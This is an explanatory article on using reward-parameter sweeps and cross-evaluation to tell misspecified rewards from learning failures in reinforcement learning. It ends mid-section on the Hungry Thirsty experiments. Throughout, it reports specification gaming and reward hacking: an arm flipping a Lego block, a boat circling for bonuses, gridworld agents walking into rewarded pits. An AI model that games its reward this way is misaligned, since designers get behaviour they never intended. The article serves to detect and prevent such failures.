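# Reward-parameter sweeps as a test for misspecified rewards in reinforcement learning

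## What a reward sweep is and how to read one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error how to act in an *environment* to collect reward. The reward is a number that a formula returns after each action. A designer writes the formula, usually as a sum of several terms, each multiplied by a number the designer chooses. In a *reward sweep*, the experimenter trains agents at many settings of these numbers and scores every agent on the same measure of task performance, separate from the reward. The sweep tests whether an agent that maximises the formula behaves as the designer intended, and how much the answer depends on the numbers.

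Suppose, for example, that the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner divides a flat into ten zones, gives the robot one point for each zone it cleans, and subtracts w points each time it hits the furniture. The number w is a *reward weight* (or reward parameter), and a *setting* is one choice of values for all the weights in a reward. The robot's *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for several actions, in each situation, or *state*. An episode is one outing from the dock, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers often count later rewards for less, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point received ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as one received immediately.

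Suppose the owner of the flat is satisfied with an outing if the robot cleans at least six zones with at most four knocks, regardless of points or w. The share of outings that meet this standard is a *task metric*, a measure of what the designer wants that is kept separate from the training reward. Training also involves chance, such as in which actions the robot tries early on. A *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run. Runs at the same setting with different seeds repeat the same experiment, and they may well end in different policies.

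A *Markov decision process* includes all of this except the metric and the seed. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines one by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each starting state, the reward function and the discount factor. With finitely many states and actions, there is always at least one optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return.

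### A wrong reward or a failure to learn

Suppose that after training, the robot cleans the two zones nearest its dock and then stops. Either of two faults could cause this. In *reward misspecification*, a policy that is optimal for the written reward does badly on the task metric. In *learning failure*, the agent does not find a policy that scores well even on the written reward.

Suppose the robot has three policies worth considering, each described by its average progress (zones cleaned) and damage (knocks) per outing. The fast policy averages (10, 8), the careful policy (7, 3), and the parked policy, which the robot is following, (2, 0). Only the careful policy passes the owner's test. At w = 2, the parked policy earns 2 points, the careful one 7 − 6 = 1, and the fast one 10 − 16 = −6. The robot is then doing what its reward favours, and more training will not help. At w = 1, the careful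 policy earns 4 points and the parked one still earns 2, so the robot has failed to find a policy that earns more under its own reward. An observer in the flat sees the same idle robot in both cases. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) demonstrates this in a small gridworld, where solving the problem exactly showed that the same walk into a pit had opposite causes.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formally defines a misspecified reward. It represents a designer's expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states (never, for a state to avoid). A reward that looks sufficient to the designer is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the real environment breaks at least one of those limits. In the paper's example, an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A designer who has the switches mixed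 up will write a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state. The agent is able to reach the safe state, so its abilities are not the problem. No reward that the confused designer would accept would work.

Good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is good either. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of agents that satisfied their objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face; the arm flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended, while a poorer algorithm that can't find it ends up closer to the intended behaviour. The same can happen with the vacuum cleaner at w = 0.5, where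 the fast policy earns 6 points and the careful one 5.5. A half-trained robot that can't yet drive well at speed may settle on the careful policy and please the owner, and another month of training would then make its behaviour worse.

### The geometry of the weights

A reward that is a weighted sum has a simple structure, and much of what a sweep can show follows from it. Let the reward at each step be w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, where the f's are features such as "cleaned a zone" or "hit a chair". Add this up over an episode, with discounting if there is any, and take the average over episodes. Sums and averages are linear, so the weights come out in front:

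J(π) = w · F(π)

Here J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, w is the list of weights, and F(π) is the list of the policy's expected feature totals, such as (10, 8) for the fast policy. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. In the example, the weights are 1 for progress and −w for damage, where this w is a single number.

Skalse reaches the same conclusion using the *occupancy measure*, a list of the discounted probabilities with which a policy makes each possible transition from one state to the next. The expected return is the dot product of this list and the list of rewards. The occupancy measure depends only on the policy and the environment, so a new reward weight leaves every policy's totals unchanged and alters only how much each total counts toward the return.

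With one free weight w, each policy is a straight line on a graph of return against w. The best achievable return at each w is the height of the topmost line. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) plots this upper surface, which is piecewise linear (straight stretches that meet at corners) and convex (the slope never decreases from left to right). *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for any number of weights. The optimal policy stays the same along each straight stretch and changes at the corners.

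For the vacuum cleaner the lines are 10 − 8w, 7 − 3w and 2:

| w | Fast: 10 − 8w | Careful: 7 − 3w | Parked: 2 | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 2 | fast |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 2 | fast |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 | fast |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | careful |
| 10 | −70 | −23 | 2 | parked |

The fast and careful lines cross where 10 − 8w = 7 − 3w, at w = 0.6. The careful and parked lines cross where 7 − 3w = 2, at w = 5/3, or about 1.67. The fast policy is best below 0.6, the careful policy between 0.6 and 1.67, and the parked policy above 1.67. By the owner's test, every w below 0.6 or above 1.67 gives a misspecified reward. A sweep over 0.1, 1 and 10 finds all three policies because it has one value in each region, but a sweep over 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 finds only the fast policy. Someone who ran only the second sweep might report that the robot's behaviour is insensitive to the penalty.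 That would be correct up to 0.6, but the best policy changes there and again at 1.67.

The return has no jumps, even at a corner, but the behaviour does. At w = 0.59 the fast policy earns 5.28 and the careful policy 5.23. An agent that stops slightly short of the optimum could end up with either policy, and its score on the owner's metric would be zero with one and the maximum with the other. At exactly w = 0.6 the two policies tie. By Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition, the reward is misspecified there too, because one of its optimal policies still hits the furniture eight times.

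Linearity also gives two ways to catch a learner that has failed. First, if a policy is optimal at two settings, it is optimal at every setting on the straight line between them, because it does at least as well as every other policy at both ends, and its margin in between is a weighted average of the margins at the ends. Second, if a designer raises one penalty and leaves the other weights alone, the optimal policy's total on the penalised feature cannot rise. Let policy 1, with progress p₁ and damage d₁, be optimal at a penalty of w₁, and policy 2, with progress p₂ and damage d₂, be optimal at a higher penalty w₂. Then p₁ − w₁d₁ ≥ p₂ − w₁d₂ and p₂ − w₂d₂ ≥ p₁ − w₂d₁. Adding the two inequalities gives (w₂ − w₁)(d₁ − d₂) ≥ 0, so d₁ is at least as large as d₂. If trained robots knock against more furniture at w = 2 than at w = 1, the written reward cannot explain it, and the experimenter should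 check the training or the seeds. The rule applies to totals with the same discounting as the return, so raw counts can deviate from it slightly. No such rule holds for the task metric, which may go up, down or both as a weight grows.

Some policies are not the best for any weight. Add a fourth, gentle policy to the example, with totals of (4, 2). It does less damage than the careful policy and makes more progress than the parked one, so neither is better on both counts. But its line, 4 − 2w, lies above the careful line only for w greater than 3 and above the parked line only for w less than 1, so it is never the highest. The policies that are best for some weight form what the multi-objective literature calls the *convex hull*, and a subset of them with at least one best policy for every weight is a *convex coverage set* in the terms of *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement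 Learning and Planning* (2021). An ideal sweep samples this set, and however fine the grid, it cannot find a policy outside the hull. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mine owner who can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site, say because it goes some way towards satisfying different clients, even though no pair of prices makes it the best choice.

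This matters less if policies can be random. A robot that chose at random before each outing, driving carefully two times in three and parking otherwise, would average 5.33 zones and 2 knocks, which is more progress than the gentle policy makes for the same damage. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when the set of achievable totals is convex, as it is once such mixtures are allowed, every policy that no other policy strictly beats on all totals at once is optimal for some choice of weights. Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on what the owner wants. If she wants four zones cleaned and at most two knocks on each outing, an average of two knocks is no use to her, and the designer needs a different term in the reward, such as a steep penalty from the third knock on, rather than a different w.

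The same source warns that an optimal policy can be wasteful when a weight is zero. A policy is wasteful if another policy does at least as well on every total and better on at least one. If all weights are positive, no optimal policy is wasteful. At w = 0, a robot that cleans ten zones with 8 knocks earns the same reward as one that cleans ten zones with 20 knocks, so which of them training produces is left to chance.

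### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

Multiply every weight by the same positive constant and every policy's return changes by that factor, so their order stays as it was. Only the ratios between weights matter to an optimal agent. This has a practical side that is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer sweeps both weights of the vacuum cleaner, a for each clean zone and b for each knock, over the values 0.5, 1 and 2. The grid is three by three and looks like nine experiments. But the ratio b/a takes only five values: 0.25 and 4 once each, 0.5 and 2 twice each, and 1 three times. Had the designer held a at 1, the same nine runs would have covered nine different rewards. (With a third term at a fixed weight, all nine combinations do differ.)

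Scaling the reward can still change how real learners behave. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. Skalse writes the objective of such an agent as the expected sum of γ^t(R + αH), where R is the reward, H is the entropy of the policy in the current state (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) and α is a fixed weight. Doubling all rewards while keeping α fixed has the same effect as halving α. For example, if an agent with α = 0.5 makes a single choice between two actions worth 1 and 0, the policy that maximises this objective picks the better action about 88 per cent of the time. Halving both rewards lowers this to 73 per cent and doubling them raises it to 98 per cent, although the same action is better in each case.

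This situation is common. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) trained agents on small grid puzzles under many different rewards, using PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.1 throughout. The size of the rewards also determines the size of the errors a network learns from, and so the size of its learning steps, unless the software rescales them. Repeated ratios in a grid are therefore still of some use. If agents at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (2, 2) differ by more than seeds can explain, the learner is sensitive to scale, and the experimenter should find that out before interpreting the rest of the grid.

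The other harmless change is *potential-based reward shaping*. Shaping means adding extra rewards along the way to make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the optimal policy survives if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. The proof rests on a cancellation. Along a path, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, with matching discounts, so after T steps the extra rewards sum to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). For a bounded potential the part with γ^T shrinks to nothing as T grows, and what remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does. Every policy's expected return shifts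 by the same amount.

If the dock has a potential of 0 and the kitchen a potential of 10, with γ = 0.9, driving into the kitchen earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points. Driving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds 0 points in total. If the designer gave 9 points for each arrival but forgot the penalty for leaving, a robot that shuttled between dock and kitchen forever would collect 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47 points, far more than the ten for cleaning the whole flat. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem in a boat-racing game, where a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track made it optimal for the agent to go round in circles hitting the same blocks.

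In tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero in every terminal state. Otherwise, the leftover part of the sum may differ between policies. This means that adding a constant to the reward at every step, which many designers would think harmless, can change which policy is best. Skalse notes that adding a constant c is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) everywhere, so it does no harm in a task that never ends. But in a task that does end, that potential isn't zero in the terminal states. If the robot can end its outing by docking, a penalty of 0.1 per step encourages it to dock early, and a bonus per step encourages it to delay, so the weight on a time penalty belongs in the sweep with the other weights.

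Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is the only form of additive transition reward guaranteed not to lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can still affect learning. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the speed of learning varies with the choice of potential. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews an older result of Wiewiora's on agents that keep their value estimates in a table. Shaping has the same effect on these agents as starting their estimates at Φ instead of zero, provided they pick actions by a rule that is unaffected by adding the same constant to every action's value, such as taking the highest. Bahrpeyma cautions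 against extending the equivalence to neural networks or to arbitrary learning rules. A potential times a weight is still a potential, so every setting in a sweep over the weight of a potential-based term has the same optimal policy, and differences between the agents can only come from how they learned.

### How to run one

The procedure is short to state.

1. Fix the task metric before any training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a reward, which is a training signal, from a metric, which is an evaluation claim, and from a constraint, which is a requirement that nobody may trade away. The metric must not contain the weights of the sweep. Returns will not do in its place: the fast policy earns 9.2 at w = 0.1 and the careful policy earns 4 at w = 1, and the comparison is meaningless because the two figures use different prices.

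2. Choose the ranges. A wide first pass in steps of ten, such as 0.1, 1 and 10, is safer than a fine one around a guess, and one weight can stay at 1 since only ratios matter. Rough estimates help to place the values. Going from fast to careful costs the robot 3 zones and saves 5 knocks, so the switch comes at a price of 3/5 of a zone per knock. A designer who can guess such totals for two behaviours knows roughly where the border lies. When the experimenter tries every combination of the listed values, the sweep is a *grid search*, and its cost climbs quickly: five values for each of three weights make 125 settings, and five seeds at each make 625 training runs.

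3. Train an agent at every setting in the same *learning context*, that is, with the same algorithm, the same hyperparameters (learning rate, network size and so on) and the same environment. If the learning rate changes along with the penalty, nobody can tell which of them did the work.

4. Score every agent on the same metric and the same evaluation episodes. An average can hide the part that matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has an example from network control in which the average reward may improve while the worst five per cent of cases get worse.

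5. Record each reward term separately, before its weight multiplies it. A return of 2 at w = 1 could be the fast policy or the parked one, and the totals (10, 8) and (2, 0) settle it immediately. They also allow *cross-evaluation*, scoring the policy from one setting by the reward of another, at the cost of one multiplication per term.

6. Repeat the important settings on fresh seeds, above all the winner and the settings on either side of a sudden change. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the setting that got it (*selection bias*, or the winner's curse), so the score that picked a setting should not double as the estimate of how good it is.

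*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends further checks when the reward looks suspicious: watching the episodes with the highest reward, computing the correlation between reward and task metric across evaluation episodes, and writing scripted policies that exploit suspected loopholes. A scripted policy that behaves well is also useful. If a careful hand-written routine gets more of the written reward than the trained robot, the robot has failed to learn, even if something else is also wrong. If the robot gets more reward than the routine but does worse on the metric, the reward ranks a bad policy above a good one. This strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the optimal policy is bad.

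### Patterns in the results

Several groups have tried to turn such readings into automatic rules. Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions, trained agents briefly on each, and fed warnings back to the model. A mean reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 0.2 triggered a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. They took a reward and a success rate both below 0.1 as a sign that the extra rewards were too weak to guide exploration, and an improvement of less than 5 per cent after more than 1,000 episodes as a sign that the agent was stuck.

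Wang and colleagues call the mismatch rule an operational heuristic, not proof of reward hacking. They found that their success-based rules raised false alarms on simulated running and hopping, where the reward is dense and there is no clear-cut success. The cut-offs also depend on the size of the reward, so doubling all the weights in a sweep can trigger the first rule or stop the second from triggering, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. Whether a return is low also depends on the highest return possible at that weight. At w = 10 the parked robot earns 2 points, which is a fifth of what a robot could earn at w = 0 but the most any policy can earn at w = 10.

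The table below lists four common patterns. The plateau and the jump involve comparing different settings. The other two involve only one setting, because returns at different weights are in different units.

| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open | A check that narrows them down |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: the metric hardly changes over a range of settings | One policy is optimal over the whole range; the settings differ only in scale; the learner gets stuck in the same place under every reward; the metric is too coarse to register the change | Compare the separate reward terms; widen the range tenfold |
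| Jump: the metric changes sharply between neighbouring settings | The optimal policy changes at a border; the learner finds the good policy at one setting and misses it at the next; a lucky or unlucky seed | Train both neighbours on fresh seeds; score each policy by the other's reward |
| Return up, metric down, as training goes on | The reward is misspecified and the agent is getting better at it; the agent is collecting shaping bonuses on the way to a policy that would still turn out well; the metric misses something the designer values | Watch the episodes with the highest return; plot each term over training |
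| Both low at the end of training | Too little training or exploration; penalties so heavy that doing almost nothing is optimal; no policy can do the task in this environment | Score a hand-written policy by the same reward and the same metric; lower the penalties; train longer |

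## A pit in a gridworld: telling a wrong reward from a failure to learn

The vacuum cleaner had only three policies worth comparing, so the best one at each weight was easy to find. Most environments allow far too many policies for that, but in a very small one a computer can still work out the optimum exactly. *Q-Learning Lab*, which presents a browser-based tool for teaching undergraduates, uses a grid of 25 cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right:

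```
S  .  .  .  .
.  W  .  P  .
.  .  .  W  .
.  P  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  G
```

The agent starts at S. Reaching the goal G gives a reward of +10, falling into a pit P gives −10, and either one ends the episode. Any other move gives −0.1. A move into a wall W or off the grid (a *bump*) also gives −0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. The discount factor is 0.95. The shortest route to the goal takes eight moves, and the shortest route to either pit takes four.

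Students can edit all the rewards, so they can run a small reward sweep. Throughout the sweep, the agent is still meant to reach the goal and stay out of the pits.

### Learning a route and computing one

In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each cell s. The number is its current estimate of the return from taking that action and then always choosing the best action afterwards. The table starts at zero. After a move that earns a reward r and leads to a cell s′, the agent updates one entry:

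Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new cell, and is zero if the episode has ended. The bracketed term is the gap between what the move now appears to be worth and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this gap that the agent closes. During training the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it picks one of the four at random. By default, α and ε are both 0.3.

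*Value iteration* computes the best policy under the written reward from the rules of the environment, without trial and error. It repeatedly replaces the value V(s) of each cell with the largest of r + γV(s′) over the four actions, until the values stop changing. An optimal policy takes an action that attains this maximum in each cell. The result does not depend on whether a learner ever finds that policy.

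*Q-Learning Lab* first tested its Q-learning program on the default rewards, because the comparison would mean little if the program had a bug. Across 10 seeds of 50,000 episodes each, with a decaying learning rate, the agent's preferred action was optimal in an average of 98.5 per cent of cells. The errors were in rarely visited cells far from the start.

### Two edits to the pit reward

The first edit changes the pit reward from −10 to +5. After 600 episodes of training, the agent walks into a pit in all 10 seeds. The second edit raises the pit reward to +20, with the same result. Both settings would score zero if the agents were scored by whether they reach the goal.

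Value iteration separates the two cases. At +5 the optimal policy still goes to the goal. Seven moves cost 0.1 each and the eighth pays 10, so with discounting the route is worth

10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

At +5, the walk into the pit is worth 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 4.29 − 0.29, or about 4.0. The route to the goal is worth 6.38, so the agent's choice of the pit is a learning failure. At +20, the walk into the pit is worth 16.86 and the route to the goal is still worth 6.38, so the agent has found the optimal policy and the fault is in the reward. Ekkachai Jueng, who wrote the paper, admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking and warns teachers against doing the same.

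Jueng attributes the failure to the pits being closer than the goal and ending the episode before the agent can discover anything better. At +5, every training episode ended in a pit. The zeros in the starting table probably contribute. Under the default rewards, the estimate for a move usually drops slightly below zero once the agent has tried it, so the agent prefers untried moves and explores the grid. But a single fall into a +5 pit raises the estimate for the last move from 0 to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the agent then prefers that move to untried ones.

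After that, the agent reaches new cells mostly through random moves. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how unlikely these are to take it to the goal. In the cell above the upper pit, the agent moves right with probability 0.3/4 = 0.075. Suppose the table already favours going back towards the pit from every cell further along. Then the five moves from there to the goal, along the top and down the right-hand edge, have a probability of 0.075⁵, or about two in a million. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls exploration by occasional random moves *dithering*, and notes that it is the most widely used method. Its weakness is that it doesn't favour moves that are worth making only because they lead to places where the agent can learn something later.

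At +5, more episodes or more random moves should eventually help, because tabular Q-learning finds the optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every cell and the learning rate is suitable. At +20, more training can only make the agent walk into the pit more reliably. A sweep scored on the task metric alone would also misplace the pit reward at which the optimal policy changes. After 600 episodes, this learner reaches the goal when trained at −10 but not at +5, so its behaviour changes somewhere between those values, while the optimal policy changes above +5.

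### Where the optimal policy changes

The border is easy to derive because the two routes can share their first three moves. After moving right three times, the agent stands directly above the upper pit. One move down pays the pit reward R immediately. The alternative is four more moves at a step cost of c each, followed by a fifth that pays 10. The pit is the better choice when

R > 10γ⁴ − c(1 + γ + γ² + γ³)

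The three shared moves cancel because they carry the same penalty either way. With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 8.145 − 0.371 = 7.774. *Q-Learning Lab* gives the same figure, which Jueng found by using bisection to locate the pit reward at which the result of value iteration switches.

The same inequality applies when the step cost changes. The map below is calculated from the paper's grid and is not a result from the paper. It assumes that a bump always costs as much as a step, which makes the border the straight line R = 8.145 − 3.710c. Each entry shows where the optimal policy ends.

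| Pit reward | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | pit | pit | pit | pit | pit | pit |
| +5 | goal | goal | pit | pit | pit | pit |
| 0 | goal | goal | goal | goal | pit | pit |
| −5 | goal | goal | goal | goal | goal | pit |
| −10 | goal | goal | goal | goal | goal | pit |
| Border | 8.15 | 7.77 | 4.44 | 0.73 | −2.98 | −10.40 |

With the pit's reward at its default of −10, entering the pit becomes optimal once the step cost exceeds 18.145/3.710, or about 4.9. The penalty for each move is then so large that the agent does best to accept a loss of 10 and end the episode four moves sooner. The +5 row is more worrying in practice, because a designer who raises the step cost from 0.1 to 1 to make the agent hurry moves the optimum from the goal to the pit. Neither testing a step cost of 1 with the pit at −10 nor testing the +5 pit at a step cost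 of 0.1 would reveal the problem.

The map has no third region because wandering forever incurs a total penalty of c/(1 − 0.95) = 20c, which is worse than walking to the goal at any positive step penalty c. That changes if the penalty for a bump, which is set separately in the tool, stays at 0.1 while the step penalty rises. The agent can then stand in its corner and bump into the edge forever for a total of −2. Walking to the goal earns less than that once the step penalty exceeds about 1.5, long before the pit becomes attractive. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) deliberately built a grid with this kind of fault. The goal gave a reward of 1, each step forward had a penalty of 1 and turning had none, so the agent kept turning and never moved forward.

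The discount factor also moves the border. At γ = 0.85 and a step cost of 0.1, the border falls to 4.90, so entering a pit worth +5 becomes optimal without any change to the rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) sets the discount factor in its gridworlds to 0.98 so that the optimal policy prefers the goal to a closer but less valuable waypoint. Jueng also trained agents with γ = 0 on the default rewards, and they never solved the task. More training would not have helped, because at γ = 0 every move that reaches neither the goal nor a pit is worth −0.1, regardless of direction.

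### Cross-evaluation

Value iteration needs the rules of the environment and a list of states short enough to go through, and a designer training a robot from camera images has neither. The reward the agent collects can't replace value iteration. Before discounting, the pit agents collect 4.7 per episode at +5 and 19.7 at +20, and neither ever reaches the goal. The mismatch rule that Wang and colleagues use would flag both.

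*SOLE-R1* (2026) uses a similar test in a robotics study where the only reward comes from a model that watches video. The paper classifies high perceived success with low true success as reward hacking, and low success on both measures as a sign that the signal is too weak to learn from. If the test used reward instead of perceived success, it would classify both pit agents as reward hackers, which is the mistake Jueng made at first.

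Cross-evaluation works better, and it needs only the policies that a sweep already produces. The table shows what the two policies in this sweep earn under each of the three rewards.

| Policy | Pit at −10 | Pit at +5 | Pit at +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal (trained at −10) | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| Walks into a pit (trained at +5 or +20) | −8.86 | 4.00 | 16.86 |

In the +5 column, an agent that never trained on this reward earns 6.38, while the agents that did train on it earn 4.00. An optimal policy must earn at least 6.38, so the agents trained at +5 did not learn one. We can conclude this without knowing what the optimal policy is.

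Failing to find a better policy is evidence that training succeeded only if the other policies are varied enough to have had a real chance of earning more. In the +20 column, the pit policy earns the most, but only value iteration rules out a third policy that earns even more. If the sweep had included only +5 and +20, every agent would have walked into a pit. All of them would have earned 4.00 under the +5 reward, so cross-evaluation would have found nothing wrong.

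The comparison also has to use the discount factor from training. With the pit reward at +8, the pit policy has a discounted return of 6.57 and the goal policy 6.38, so the pit policy is optimal. Without discounting, the returns are 7.7 and 9.3, and an experimenter who compared those would wrongly conclude that an agent that enters the pit had failed to learn. In an environment with randomness, both returns should be averaged over many episodes, and the difference between them should be larger than the noise.

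*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) and *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) call this calculation *generalized policy evaluation*. As with the vacuum cleaner, it needs only each policy's feature totals. In the grid, the goal policy's discounted totals are 6.03 for steps and 0.698 for arriving at the goal, and the pit policy's are 2.85 for steps and 0.857 for falling into a pit. These four numbers are enough to calculate both policies' returns at every point of the map.

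*Generalized policy improvement* makes the check stronger. It combines several policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. If the values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as each of the originals and often better, so it may beat a badly trained agent even where no single policy from the sweep does.

The experimenter can also compare the trained policy with the best experience the agent generated during training, as Berseth (2025) does in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* A large gap means that the agent found good behavior but failed to learn it. In the +5 case, the gap would be close to zero because every training episode ended in a pit. This would point to exploration as the cause, provided the experimenter already knew from another source that 4.0 was not the best possible.

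### Comparing trajectories by hand

The better policy can come from a human expert instead of a sweep. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) gives the example of a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The designer computes the reward of the pilot's trajectory and of the program's. As with the vacuum cleaner's hand-written routine, if the pilot's reward is higher, the learning algorithm is at fault; otherwise, the reward function is. Ng calls this the *optimization verification test*. In his lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, he checks the simulator first. If the program flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault.

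Ng points out that the pilot need not be optimal, only better than the program. Such a pilot is enough to show that the algorithm failed, but is less reliable for showing that the reward is wrong. Suppose a person in the +5 grid dawdles and reaches the goal in 16 moves. That trajectory earns 3.56, less than the 4.00 for the pit, so the test attributes the failure to the reward. The reward does rank these two trajectories wrongly, but its optimal policy still goes to the goal, so a properly trained agent would get there.

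The boat-racing agent that went round in circles fails the same test more convincingly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, so, as with the pit at +20, the bad behaviour earned more than the reference.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the idea before any training. It compares two trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nobody would prefer the crash, but seven of the nine published reward functions for which the comparison was possible gave the crash trajectory the higher return. The paper also looks closely at eight papers that used shaping rewards, only three of which reported the return of their trained policies. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether frequent collisions come from the reward or from poor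 optimisation.

It also suggests a test for loopholes, which is to change a trajectory just enough to remove its bad behaviour and then compare the returns. In the grid, this means replacing the last move into the pit with the remaining steps to the goal. At +20 the return drops from 16.86 to 6.38, so the reward has a loophole. At +5 the return rises from 4.00 to 6.38, so the reward does not have this particular loophole.

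With more than two trajectories, the comparison becomes a ranking. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) calls a reward *order-preserving* if successful trajectories earn more than unsuccessful ones, and checks this on stored trajectories to avoid retraining. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the ranking into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks the two trajectories in each pair, and the same two are also ranked by their return under the reward. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs.

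The person ranks the 8-move route to the goal first, the 16-move route second and the walk into the pit last. The score for these three is 1 with the pit at −10, 1/3 at +5 and −1/3 at +20. The +5 reward scores below 1 even though its optimal policy is right. Muslimani and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage when the agent's behaviour during learning matters too. In their study, 11 practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41 per cent more often when they had access to the score.

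A reward can rank successes above failures and still make some failures more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), a learned model scores robots on tasks such as opening the middle drawer. During training the robots succeeded more often, but they also moved the wrong object more often, even though the model's scores still separated successes from failures. The paper's explanation is that when training penalises departures from the starting policy, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Most of the outcomes that moving the wrong object could replace were failures with even lower scores. Similarly, the +5 pit is worth less than the goal but more than anything else an agent is likely to find early in training. *CriticHack* therefore recommends comparing the score of each kind of failure with the scores of the outcomes it could replace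 before training begins.

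## Hungry Thirsty: thousands of reward functions under different algorithms

The agents in the pit grid had different rewards but learned in nearly the same way. A reward that works with one learning rate or algorithm may fail with another. Researchers have measured how often this happens by training agents on thousands of rewards in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another.

### Searching for the best reward

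Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of a reward as a search problem. The search needs a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments and a fitness function F, which scores everything the agent does in an environment from its first step to its last. F is the task metric. The *optimal reward function* is the candidate that gives the highest expected F when the agent learns from it:

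r* = argmax E[F(history of the agent learning from r)]

An agent that could plan perfectly from the start would do best with F itself as its reward, provided F can be written as a reward. A learning agent makes mistakes, which also count towards its score on F, so it can score higher with a different reward that leads it to good behaviour sooner. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis likewise treat the agent's reward as something the designer chooses to serve the designer's own goals.

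In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent runs for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, and food appears in the boxes only after step 10,000. F counts meals, so an agent with F as its reward learns nothing in the first half. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards has a penalty of 0.05 for most hungry steps but only 0.01 when a box is half open. Agents trained on it learn to open boxes before food appears, so they are ready when it does.

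Their other experiment, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 6 × 6 grid with walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random for each agent. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. F counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so water has no value of its own. A reward function consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

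| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

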